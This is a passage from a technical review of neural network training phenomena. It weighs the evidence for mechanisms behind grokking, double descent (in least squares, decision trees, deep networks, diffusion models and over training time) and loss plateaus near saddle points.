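The circuit account rests mainly on measurement. Nanda and colleagues found that some measures of the generalising circuit improved smoothly before test accuracy jumped, so the network was making progress during the apparent standstill. Truong and colleagues found that the clock-like pattern in the weights formed while the norm was falling, but they did not intervene on the circuit, so their result shows only that the timing matches. Prieto and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network that had grokked without weight decay, which suggests that such a circuit can become dominant without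 the advantage that Varma and colleagues describe.

A researcher can also miss a regularity by measuring the wrong quantity. In the transformer with layer normalisation, the total norm at generalisation varied by 15 to 17 per cent as the training share changed. The norm of the output layer, which still affects the size of the scores, varied by only 3 to 5 per cent.

Some measurements fit too many mechanisms to choose between them. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) approximate each training step to write a network's prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels. They use the sizes of these weights to measure how complex the learned function is. In both grokking and double descent, unusual test curves coincided with a gap between the function's complexity on training inputs and on test inputs. This gap usefully links the two phenomena,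 but any mechanism that makes a network treat familiar and new inputs differently could produce it.

### Several predictions with the same constants

Researchers can test a mechanism with adjustable constants more strictly by fitting the constants to some of the data and then predicting the rest. They can also check whether curves from different systems collapse onto a single curve after a rescaling implied by the mechanism.

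Truong and colleagues repeated the clamp experiment for several values of p. Separate fits for the four usable values gave exponential rates of 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07. The formula accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the delay when it used one shared rate of about 7.5 and a separate starting height for each p.

The collapse is little evidence for the exact rescaling, even though it looks convincing. Truong and colleagues divided each norm by the value at which networks normally generalise on that task, but the raw norm still accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation, and some other rescalings did almost exactly as well as theirs. The formula also predicted poorly outside the fitted range. For p = 41 and a multiple of 1.30, it predicted about 100,000 steps, but the actual number was about 39,000. The same exponential shape fitted a transformer without layer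 normalisation, but only with a rate of about 15.

An experiment by Kumar and colleagues better distinguishes the lazy-to-rich account from explanations based on the initial weight norm. They varied both α and the scale σ of the initial weights in a two-layer network. The final test loss and the distance the weights moved relative to their starting size depended on α and σ only through the product σ²α, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts. If the initial norm had a separate effect, networks with the same product but different norms should have behaved differently.

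*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tests predictions on new cases. It fits the times that networks of different sizes take to memorise and to generalise, then extrapolates to predict which sizes should grok. The extrapolation implies that this range of sizes narrows as p grows. Consistent with this, no size tried for p = 193, 197 and 199 gave a delay in all ten seeds. This is good evidence for a race between two processes, but weaker evidence for any one of the four candidates, since each could explain why networks memorise first.

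### Recovering a known cause from simulated curves

The remaining test checks the analysis instead of the network. Researchers generate curves from each candidate mechanism, add realistic noise, and run the analysis they plan to use on the real data. They then count how often it identifies the mechanism that generated the curves.

Suppose the analysis correctly assigns 90 per cent of the curves from mechanism A to A, but also assigns 40 per cent of those from mechanism B to A. If the two mechanisms were equally likely to begin with, the probability that a curve assigned to A came from A is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69, which leaves nearly one chance in three that it came from B.

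In the clamp experiment, Truong and colleagues measured the delay at nine multiples between 0.85 and 1.25, and an exponential accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation. That score cannot identify the exponential as the right formula, because a wrong formula can fit about as well. If one generates nine delays that follow their exponential exactly and fits a power law to them, the power law accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the delay.

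Comparing both formulas on the same real data is more informative. For the delays of 1,492, 4,077 and 13,426 steps, the exponential accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variation and the power law for 99.1 per cent. That favours the exponential, though three points are very few. The finding that a higher norm lengthens the delay holds under either formula, but a theory built to derive the exponential would be explaining a shape that the fit alone does not establish.

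Simulations include only the mechanisms someone thought of. An analysis that perfectly separates two simulated mechanisms may still strongly favor one of them when the real cause is neither.

### Adding an ingredient to produce grokking

Networks trained on handwritten digits do not normally grok. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking in one by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and greatly enlarging the initial weights. They also induced weaker grokking in a network that classifies film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, and in one that predicts a property of molecules, with initial weights three times the usual size. Jeffares and van der Schaar observe that grokking outside arithmetic-like tasks has generally required enlarged initial weights.

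These experiments show that large initial weights can cause grokking, but not that they caused it in modular addition, where networks grok with initial weights of ordinary size.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark recognise this difficulty and add a step to their explanation. They argue that in modular addition, a network with poor representations needs a larger norm than one with good representations, so an ordinary starting norm is effectively too large for the solution that generalises. In support, they found that the transformer's norm rose while the network memorised and fell below its initial value as the network generalised. This evidence comes from the original task, so it supports their explanation there more directly than the image experiments do.

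Even in the digit network, it is unclear how enlarging the weights caused the delay, because it set off several candidate mechanisms at once. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by lowering α without shrinking the enlarged weights, which suggests that the weights mattered because they made the network lazy. Prieto and colleagues studied a version trained with cross-entropy, with weights 100 times the usual size. Softmax collapse affected nearly all its training examples from the start, and the network could improve further only after weight decay had shrunk the weights.

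### Where the candidates fit together

For networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, much of this evidence can be arranged into one causal chain. The network first memorises its training examples, and further training then mostly enlarges its scores. Larger weights slow the change in its features. Without weight decay, the scores may grow until rounding errors stop learning. Weight decay eventually makes the penalty for further growth larger than the benefit, so the remaining updates change the features, and the generalising circuit comes to determine the network's outputs.

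Kumar and colleagues tested part of this chain in a transformer. With α at 0.5 and weight decay at 1, the transformer grokked after a long delay. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4, which makes training lazier, brought it back. Weight decay and laziness had opposite effects on the delay, as they would if they acted on the same process.

Other links are less secure. The evidence that a falling norm leads to a new circuit rests on timing. The clamp experiment also counts against the idea that growing weights explain the whole delay, because a long delay remained even when the clamp stopped the total norm from growing. The output layer could still have grown while the others shrank, although the layers' shares of the norm shifted by only about 0.06. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal role of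 the weight norm as unclear. The clamp experiment has since settled much of that question for small networks without normalisation, but not for other networks.

The chain may also be incomplete. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a solvable model with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones. The initial weights, the strength of the useful signal, the regularisation and the amount of data together determine whether and when the model groks. Near the interpolation threshold, the model can learn the useful feature almost perfectly and still do badly on new data, because it keeps some weight on the irrelevant ones. This effect isn't central to any of the four candidate mechanisms.

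Not every case of grokking follows the chain. Kumar and colleagues trained a squared-error network that grokked without softmax, weight decay or a fall in its norm. The cause of grokking therefore depends on the combination of network, loss and training method.

### Grokking in language model pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains that the usual definition of grokking does not fit this stage well, because a model typically sees each piece of text only about once and so has no long period of further training on examples it has already mastered. The study adapts the definition and looks for grokking in large models. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the study tested abilities after additional fine-tuning,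 so the pattern may not come from pretraining alone. They also object that it defined grokking by training loss, without a separate set of test examples.

Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They treated a pair as a training example if either the correct or the incorrect form of its key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and as a test example otherwise.

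For five kinds of grammatical pattern, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before they did on the unfamiliar ones. For a sixth, there was no lag. To check whether the lag came from the sizes of the two groups, Muckatira and colleagues divided the pairs at random 1,000 times. For each of the five patterns, the random divisions rarely produced a lag as long as the real one in at least two training runs.

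This is good evidence of delayed generalisation in small language models, but it is quite different from classical grokking, because the models did not first reach perfect accuracy on the familiar phrases and the lag was only a few hundred steps. The unfamiliar examples were also new only in their wording, since the models could have seen the same grammatical rule in many other sentences. Phrases that appear word for word in the training text probably also contain more common words. Dividing the phrases at random removes this difference, but it also removes the difference in exposure. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar phrases with equally common words would be a stronger test.

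Muckatira and colleagues also did not test the four candidate mechanisms. They measured changes in the models' attention and internal representations, but did not vary the weight norm, the output scale or the precision of the softmax. Prieto and colleagues tried their optimiser on a language model, GPT-2 Small, which they trained for one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles. The correct token was among the model's five most probable choices 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent after ordinary training. Removing the growth of the scores did not help in this case, but a single pass may not have caused the overfitting that the optimiser is meant to prevent.

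## Double descent: one shape, several causes

Least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear formula to data, is an exactly solvable toy model of double descent. Its test error follows the whole curve as the number of features grows, and many researchers use it to explain the same curve in neural networks. But random forests show the curve for a different reason, and a neural network can show it over training time without changing size.

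### Least squares near the threshold

Suppose the training data form a table X with n rows, one per example, and p columns, one per feature. The features may be ordinary measurements or random features, which are fixed random functions of the input, like the outputs of an untrained layer. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The targets are y = Xβ* + e, where β* holds the best possible coefficients and e holds the remaining errors, which have variance s².

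When p is smaller than n, one set of coefficients minimises the squared training error, but when p is larger, infinitely many sets fit the training data exactly. Researchers usually study the minimum-norm solution, the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, because gradient descent started from zero converges to it.

*Double Descent Demystified* traces the test error to the singular value decomposition of X. This decomposition finds perpendicular directions v_r in the space of features. Each direction has a singular value σ_r, which measures how much the training examples vary along it, and a matching pattern u_r across the examples. For a new input x, the errors in the training targets change the prediction by

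Σ_r (1/σ_r) × (x·v_r) × (u_r·e).

The factor 1/σ_r causes the peak. Least squares estimates a slope by dividing a change in the target by a change in the input, so if the inputs hardly vary along some direction, it divides the errors by a small number. An error of 1 in the targets shifts the slope by 0.1 when the singular value is 10, but by 2 when it is 0.5. The prediction for a new input that lies far along the poorly covered direction is then badly wrong.

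Small singular values are most likely when p is close to n. With p fixed, the first example covers one direction. Each later example overlaps partly with the earlier ones, so less of it points in a new direction. When n reaches p, the last direction depends on the part of a single example that doesn't overlap with the others. Further examples add variation along every direction, including the weak ones.

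When the features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, the average squared error that the noise causes is s² times the expected sum of 1/σ_r². This is the variance part of the test error, the part that comes from differences between one training set and another. A standard result on random matrices gives its value:

- s²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1
- s²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1

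The formulas mirror each other because swapping the rows and columns of X leaves its non-zero singular values unchanged. For p between the two ranges, the average is infinite because a few training sets with a singular value very close to zero dominate it.

Above the threshold there is also a bias, an error that remains after averaging over training sets. The n examples span only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the coefficients along the others to zero. If the squared coefficients in β* add up to 1 and the signal has no preferred direction, the missing part contributes 1 − n/p on average. With n = 100 and s² = 1, the results are:

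| Features p | Smallest singular value, roughly | Variance | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 11.11 | 0.09 | 11.20 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |

The totals leave out the noise in the test targets themselves, which adds the same amount to every row.

This toy model has a peak and a second descent, but it gives no reason to prefer large models. With 20 features the total error is only 0.25. Past the threshold it is 1 − 100/p + 100/(p − 101), which never falls below 1, the error from predicting zero every time. A very large linear model does well only if most of the signal lies along directions in which the data vary strongly, since the training examples then reveal most of it. *Double Descent Demystified* found a peak in all four of its data sets, but low error beyond the peak in all except the World Health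 Organization's data on life expectancy. So even in least squares, the peak and the success of very large models need separate explanations.

The same work tested this explanation of the peak by removing the factors it depends on. Setting the small singular values to zero shrank or removed the peak, as did restricting the test inputs to the directions in which the training data varied most. The peak also disappeared when the targets came from an exactly linear rule, which made e zero. In real data, e can include random noise, a curved relationship, or the effect of a missing feature, so a peak can occur even when every target is correct.

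### Trees and a change of axis

Belkin and colleagues reported double descent in boosting and random forests. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated those experiments in *A U-turn on Double Descent* and showed that the horizontal axis combined two ways of adding parameters.

A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, by applying a series of tests to their features, and predicts the average target in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, so they had to average several fully grown trees to add more parameters. They plotted both stages on one axis, the total number of leaves, and the second descent began exactly where they switched from a single tree to a forest.

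Curth and colleagues then varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, the error either fell and levelled off or followed the textbook U-shaped curve. Adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only lowered the error. They could move the peak or remove it by starting to average trees at a smaller number of leaves.

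Boosting, which builds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, gave the same result. The original experiment first increased the number of trees until the training error was about zero, then increased the number of separate boosted models being averaged. The second descent again began at this switch.

Linear regression is a harder case because there seems to be only one way to add parameters. Curth and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to finding n main directions in the features, without using the targets, and then fitting ordinary least squares along those directions. Past p = n, extra features therefore improve the directions without adding coefficients fitted to the targets.

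Fitting fewer than n directions let the researchers start adding these excess features earlier, which moved the peak or removed it. Alternating between adding directions and adding excess features produced several peaks. A second descent also occurred in models that never fitted their training data exactly, so exact fitting does not cause the error to fall again, although the two coincide in the usual experiment.

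In the tree experiment, an experimenter chose when to start averaging, whereas in regression the minimum-norm rule makes the switch automatically at p = n. Anyone who keeps adding random features in the usual way will see the peak, so it isn't just an artifact of plotting. The two accounts of regression are compatible. Small singular values explain why the peak is so high, and Curth and colleagues found that excess features make such values less likely in the table of fitted directions.

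A decision tree involves no such division by small singular values, so a researcher who inferred the least-squares mechanism from the forest's curve would be wrong, even though both curves come from the same 2018 paper. The two cases are similar at a coarser level, because averaging trees and adding excess features both make a prediction less sensitive to individual noisy targets.

Curth and colleagues measured this sensitivity with an effective number of parameters. All the methods they studied predict a weighted sum of the training targets, Σ s_i(x)y_i. The effective number is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs and multiplied by n, the number of training examples. A method that averages the targets of the k nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so its effective number is n/k. With 10,000 training examples, that is 10,000 effective parameters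 for one neighbour and 1,000 for ten.

In all three methods, the effective number on test inputs stopped rising at the switch and then fell. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against it, the curve became an ordinary U with no second descent. This resolves the apparent conflict with the textbook curve, since the models with more parameters were effectively simpler. But it only partly explains the second descent. If each target has independent noise with variance s², the variance of a prediction is s² times its sum of squared weights, so the effective number is a rescaled measure of variance. Its fall shows that variance decreases past the peak, but explaining that decrease still requires examining each method.

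### What carries over to deep networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately left out neural networks and did not claim that their account covers them. The main evidence on deep networks comes from *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019). *Deep Double Descent* varied the width of image classifiers, both ordinary convolutional networks and ResNet18s (an 18-layer design with shortcuts between layers), and the size of transformers that translate text. Most of the image experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

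The least-squares account predicts that noisier targets will raise the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by replacing a share of the training labels with random wrong ones. A ResNet18's error levelled off near the threshold with the original CIFAR-10 labels, but peaked with added noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports a similar result for two-layer networks trained on 4,000 handwritten digits. The networks' error fell steadily when the labels were clean, but peaked when 10 or 20 per cent were wrong.

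Some networks peak without any added noise, including ResNet18s on CIFAR-100. The linear account can explain this in two ways. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) points out that CIFAR-100 has many more wrong or ambiguous labels than CIFAR-10. The network may also be unable to represent the true pattern exactly. Because the account allows a peak with either clean or noisy labels, finding one hardly tests it. The growth of the peak with added noise is better evidence.

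The location of the peak fits less neatly. In least squares, the threshold is at p = n however noisy the targets are. In convolutional networks, label noise moves the threshold towards larger models, and the peak moves with it, as *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found. Data augmentation, which trains the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, has the same effect. The peak therefore follows the point at which the network can fit its training data, but the parameter count alone does not determine that point. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), the peak for ResNets with data augmentation came slightly before the threshold. The suggested reason is that the experiment changed the width in steps too coarse to locate either exactly.

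The formulas also imply that more data can make a model worse. With 110 features and s² = 1, the variance is 0.85 for 50 examples and 11.1 for 100, because the extra examples bring the model close to its threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect in translation. Some transformers did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000, although the larger set helped at most model sizes. This correct prediction is surprising, and it would not follow just from the claim that large models generalise well.

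Regularisation, any restraint on how closely a model fits its training data, should flatten the peak. In least squares, a penalty of strength λ on the squared coefficients replaces the factor 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ). With λ = 10, the factor for a singular value of 0.5 drops from 2 to about 0.05, while the factor for a singular value of 10 barely changes, from 0.1 to 0.09. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same experiments, says that networks show the curve when they train without regularisation or early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-out data stops improving. Data augmentation alone did not always remove the peak, which is consistent with this explanation because a weak penalty leaves most of the amplification in place.

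Nakkiran and colleagues found that ensembling, or averaging the predictions of several networks, helped considerably near the threshold. This suggests that much of the error there is variance, but it does little to identify the source of that variance, since averaging also helps decision trees.

The results support a version of the linear account in which a network that can barely fit its data is unusually sensitive to errors in that data. Nakkiran and colleagues believed that similar mechanisms might operate in linear models and deep networks, but called the mechanism in deep networks an open question. Their experiments varied the noise, the data and the training method. Unlike the tests of the linear model, they did not measure or remove small singular values inside the networks.

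### Measures of effective complexity

Because the number of parameters alone does not locate the peak, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed measuring a training procedure's effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error on average. This measure depends on the network, the data and the length of training. They suggested that increasing it lowers test error when it is well below or well above n, the number of training examples, but may raise or lower test error when it is close to n.

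This definition explains why label noise and data augmentation shift the peak, since both make the training set harder to fit. But Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to set the cut-off for "nearly zero" (they used 10 per cent) or to decide how wide the region around n should be. The definition also identifies where a peak may occur without explaining what causes it.

The effective number of parameters used by Curth and colleagues describes the fitted model instead of its capacity. Jeffares and colleagues applied this measure to neural networks to find the gap in complexity in grokking and double descent. As networks with one hidden layer that distinguished cats from dogs grew past the threshold, their effective number of parameters kept rising on training images but fell on test images. One would expect this internal change if larger networks fitted the noise in a way that affected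 new images less. The evidence is still a correlation, because Jeffares and colleagues did not change the effective number while holding everything else fixed.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains double descent in terms of compressibility, which is how short a description of the trained model can be. During the second descent, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, which gives a reason for them to generalise better. The paper shows the curve for both a ResNet18 and a linear model, and argues that one explanation covers both. The singular values are still a more specific explanation for the height of the peak than compressibility is.

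### A peak without a benefit in diffusion models

In diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, the first half of the curve can appear without the second. During training, the network learns to predict random noise that has been added to an image. This is a form of regression, since the loss is a squared error, so one might expect the usual second descent.

In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) solved a random-feature version of the problem and trained networks with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small photographs of faces. They paired each of n images with m fixed noise patterns, making nm training pairs. In the solvable model, test error began rising when p was comparable to n and peaked much later, when p was comparable to nm.

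Past the peak, the variance fell, as it does in ordinary regression, but the bias kept growing, and the error levelled off above its first minimum. Urfin and colleagues explain that unregularised training moves the model towards the best denoiser for the training images, and a model that reaches it reproduces those images instead of generating the new ones the researchers want.

Common image models train on each image with about 2,000 noise patterns. For 50,000 images, nm (the number of images times the noise patterns per image) would be 100 million, so a model can be on the rising part of the curve without coming near the peak. Large models still did best when Urfin and colleagues regularised them, using a penalty in the solvable model and early stopping in the networks. Someone who recognised the peak's cause and assumed that larger models would therefore bring their usual benefit would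 have left out the regularisation and got a worse model.

### Double descent over training time

The test error of a single network can also fall, rise and fall again as training continues. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this in large ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise. In medium-sized networks, the test error fell and then rose, and in small ones it only fell. In the large networks, it peaked roughly when the training error approached zero.

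Effective model complexity offers a single explanation for double descent over training time and over model size. Training a network for longer lets it fit more examples, so more training can push it past the threshold, just as more width can. If this is right, the two are the same phenomenon plotted against different variables.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, found evidence against this. As networks grow, variance typically rises and then falls. But when they trained a five-layer convolutional network, its variance rose throughout training, including during the second descent, so something other than falling variance must have reduced the error. They also showed that a linear model with far fewer features than examples, and therefore far from its interpolation threshold, can have the same error curve over training time.

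Their explanation is that different parts of a model go through the ordinary U at different times. For a linear model with independent features, the test error is a constant plus one term for each feature:

U(t) = a(1 − r)^(2t) + v(1 − (1 − r)^t)²

Here t is the number of training steps, a is the error from not having learned the feature, v is the error from fitting noise, and r is the speed of learning, which equals the learning rate times the variance of the feature. Over time, the a term shrinks and the v term grows, so the error curve is U-shaped.

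One of their examples has two features with a = 2.25. Suppose v = 2 for both. With a common learning rate of 0.05, one feature has r = 0.05 and the other r = 0.001125. The sum of the two features' terms starts at 4.5 and falls to about 3.2 after 16 steps, as the model learns the fast feature. It rises to 3.8 after about 75 steps as the model overfits that feature, then falls to about 3.1 after 670 steps, when the slow feature has caught up. If the slow feature gets a learning rate about 44 times higher, both terms reach their minimum together and the sum falls to 2.1 after 15 steps, which removes the hump and lowers the best error.

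Heckel and Yilmaz then tried this remedy on networks trained with 20 per cent label noise. Their analysis of the convolutional network's starting weights indicated that its last layer would learn faster than the others. Lowering the learning rate of that layer alone removed the double descent and improved the best test error. In a ResNet18, lowering the learning rate of the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the match with the toy model, because they took place in the target networks.

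The theory connecting the linear model to the networks is weaker. For two-layer networks, Heckel and Yilmaz proved only an upper limit on the test error, which can have a hump even if the error itself has none. The proof also requires the width to grow at least as fast as n^10, although they note that better analysis could lower this exponent.

### Slow features and noisy labels

In Stephenson and Lee's toy model, the difference in learning speed comes from the data. Some features are informative but slow to learn, and the noise affects only the fast ones. The model first learns the fast features, then fits their noise, and finally benefits from the slow ones. Stephenson and Lee chose this noise because noise spread evenly over all features would not have produced the double descent curve. The curve is therefore weak support for their explanation, and the model's further predictions matter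 more.

The toy model predicts that double descent over time needs a minimum amount of noise, and that above a second, higher level the first minimum will be better than the second. Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet18s of several widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10 per cent label noise and ten random seeds per setting. Both predictions held. They saw no double descent below 2.5 per cent noise, and the wide networks did best at the end of training at moderate noise levels but at the first minimum at 10 per cent. The model also predicts that very large networks will lose the hump. This did not happen at any width they tried, though they suspect that their networks were too small to show it.

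They also removed the double descent in two ways. In one, they kept only the 100 strongest patterns of variation in the training images, which account for 90 per cent of the variance. The hump disappeared, as it should if slow features cause the second descent. But discarding the other patterns also removed useful information and raised the test error, so the experiment changed more than the order of learning.

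In the other, cleaner intervention, they replaced the last layer's weights at different points in training with an estimate of the values those weights would eventually reach, and left the earlier layers alone. The hump disappeared at every noise level, and the test error was equal to or lower than that of ordinary training.

This result shows that crossing the threshold is not sufficient for a peak, and that the hypothesis about effective model complexity leaves out whatever decides whether one occurs. Stephenson and Lee regard the result as a counterexample to the hypothesis, since the procedure passes its threshold without a peak. That seems too strong, because the hypothesis predicts only that the error may rise near the threshold, which allows for a smooth fall.

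Heckel and Yilmaz, who think the last layer learns too early, removed the hump by slowing that layer. Stephenson and Lee, who stress how long the last layer goes on learning, removed the hump by finishing its training at once. Both interventions stop the last layer from going through its own cycle of learning and overfitting while the earlier layers are at a different stage. Together they support the idea that mismatched timing causes the curve, but they do not settle which part of the network is late. Applying both interventions to one network and recording how quickly each layer changes would help answer that.

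### A solvable account of the whole curve

*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) derives the error curve for a linear "student" trained on examples from a fixed linear "teacher". The test error is ½(1 + Q − 2R), where R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's and Q measures the size of the student's weights. Both start at zero, so the error starts at 0.5.

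For example, learning the fast features might raise both R and Q to 0.5, giving an error of 0.25. Overfitting might then raise Q to 0.9 without improving R, increasing the error to 0.45. If the slow features later bring R to 0.9 and Q to 1, the error falls to 0.1, completing the hump. Unlike the model of Stephenson and Lee, this one does not require the slow features to be free of noise, and it can produce the hump even when the labels contain no noise.

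Pezeshki and colleagues compared the solution with ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent label noise, averaging over 50 random seeds. They varied training time and weight decay. With strong weight decay, neither system overfitted. With moderate weight decay, both had U-shaped error curves, and with little, both showed double descent. A match across three regimes is less likely to occur by chance than a match with one curve. But the match is qualitative and between error patterns, and other accounts in which weight decay suppresses late learning could predict the same order.

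Later work has added more ways to produce the curve. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) finds factors in two-layer linear networks that are absent from one-layer models, including the strength of the relationships between inputs and outputs. It also finds another scenario in which the hump can occur. An explanation that is correct for a one-layer toy model can therefore miss a cause that appears when a second layer is added. *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (Borkar, 2025) derives a similar pattern from gradient descent with a fast and a slow time scale, and presents this as a plausible explanation.

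Whether double descent appears can also depend on what is measured. Urfin and colleagues mention work by Marion and Wu on diffusion models in which a measure of generated image quality showed double descent over training time but the test loss did not.

For image classifiers with noisy labels, the evidence favours mismatched learning speeds over the idea that training time is simply another form of model size. The interventions work in real networks, and the steadily rising variance is hard to reconcile with the mechanism that makes test error peak as model size grows. It is less clear whether the mismatch is mainly between layers or between features of the data, and the answer may differ between networks.

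### Language models

Transformers can show double descent on text. In the translation models of Nakkiran and colleagues, test loss rose to a peak and then fell as model size grew, without added label noise. But the models trained for 80,000 steps on no more than about 200,000 sentence pairs, so they saw the same sentences many times and the larger ones could fit them closely.

Large language models are pretrained with roughly a single pass through the text, and Jeffares and van der Schaar note that scaling studies of these models do not show double descent. It is also absent in vision transformers, which apply the same architecture to images.

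A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and that tokens and parameters behave like the examples and features in least squares. With n = 100 and p = 5, the variance would be 5/94 of s², or about 0.05 s², far from the peak. Tokens in a text are not independent and parameters are not fixed features, so the figure means little. It is safer to conclude that such a model is well below its interpolation threshold, because the model cannot predict every next token exactly.

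The missing peak does not distinguish between the explanations. The least-squares account and effective model complexity both place these models far below the threshold. The accounts based on learning speeds require a stage in which the network fits the noise in particular examples, and a network trained in a single pass has little opportunity to do so. A more informative experiment would train language models of many sizes for many passes over a small, fixed set of text, then vary noise, regularisation and learning rates as researchers have done with image classifiers.

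## Loss plateaus: saddle points, hidden progress and instability

In double descent over training time, test error falls a second time because some parts of a network learn later than others. Late learning can also cause a plateau in the training loss. A model with two weights produces such a plateau, and its equation can be solved exactly. In larger networks, a plateau may have the same cause, but it may also come from a task that gives the network very little to learn from at first, from attention that is slow to form, or from a learning rate that is too high.

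### A plateau from two weights

Suppose the correct output is Sx, where x is an input with mean zero and S is the strength of the target. An ordinary linear model multiplies x by one weight, while the toy model multiplies it by two in turn, a and b, as a two-layer network would, so its output is abx. Its loss is half the average squared error, E(S − ab)²/2, where E is the variance of the input.

Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

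da/dt = bE(S − ab) and db/dt = aE(S − ab).

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so when both are tiny, neither moves much, even though the error is large. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this dependence dynamical feedback in *Position* and recommend studying models of this type before more complicated ones.

The rates also imply that a² − b² never changes, so weights that start equal stay equal. Write u for the product ab. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)E(S − u), and since a² and b² both equal u,

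du/dt = 2uE(S − u).

The solution, with u₀ as the starting value, is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

u(t) = S / [1 + (S/u₀ − 1)e^(−2SEt)].

It reaches half its final value when the second term in the brackets equals 1, which happens at

t = ln(S/u₀ − 1) / (2SE).

With S = E = 1 and u₀ = 10^−4, so that both weights start at 0.01, this time is about 4.6. With u₀ = 10^−8 it is about 9.2. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 these times correspond to about 460 and 920 steps.

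The model is learning throughout the plateau. With u₀ = 10^−4, u grows almost a hundredfold by t = 2.3, to 0.0099, but the loss only falls from 0.500 to 0.490. By t = 6.9 the loss is 0.00005. A linear model with one weight has no such delay, because its weight moves fastest at the start. It is halfway to the target at t = 0.69.

The formula predicts that smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau, but each hundredfold cut in u₀ adds only 2.3 units of time. It also predicts that if there are several independent inputs, each with its own pair of weights, the model learns those with the largest SE first. If we add an input with S = 1 and E = 0.25 to the example, its halfway time is 18.4. When the model has learned 99 per cent of the first input's target, it has learned about 0.3 per cent of the second's. The loss therefore drops from 0.625 to about 0.125 and plateaus again.

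Both plateaus occur near saddle points. At a saddle point, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, but moving the weights away from it lowers the loss in some directions and raises it in others, like the ground at a mountain pass. In the two-weight model, a = b = 0 is a saddle point. The loss falls if the weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs. The second plateau is near another saddle point, where the model has learned the first input and the second pair of weights is still close to zero. Researchers call this pattern of pauses and drops saddle-to-saddle learning.

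### Which predictions carry over to larger networks

The slow, logarithmic effect of initial weight size turns out to be special to networks with two small layers. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied deep networks in which the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. Early in training, the strength w of each small layer grows at a rate roughly proportional to Γw^(r−1), where Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. Solving this equation gives the length of the first plateau:

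- for r = 1, it is proportional to 1/Γ and does not depend on ε
- for r = 2, it is proportional to ln(1/ε)/Γ
- for r = 3 or more, it is proportional to 1/(Γε^(r−2))

When two layers start with small weights, making those weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by a fixed amount. With three such layers, it makes the plateau 10 times longer, and with four, 100 times longer. The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality.

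Rawal and DeWeese tested this in simulations with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they set the one unknown constant using the smallest initial scale, then predicted the plateau's length at all the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with the simulated times across 12 random initialisations. This is much better evidence than a matching curve. The networks were still idealised, because they had smooth activation functions and learned by gradient flow on the squared loss averaged over the whole input distribution, without the noise of small batches.

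The prediction about the order of learning is less successful. Rawal and DeWeese show that a network of this kind with a single output learns all the features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions that the target and the data fix in advance. The toy model learned its inputs one at a time because each had its own pair of weights, whereas features in a fully connected network share weights.

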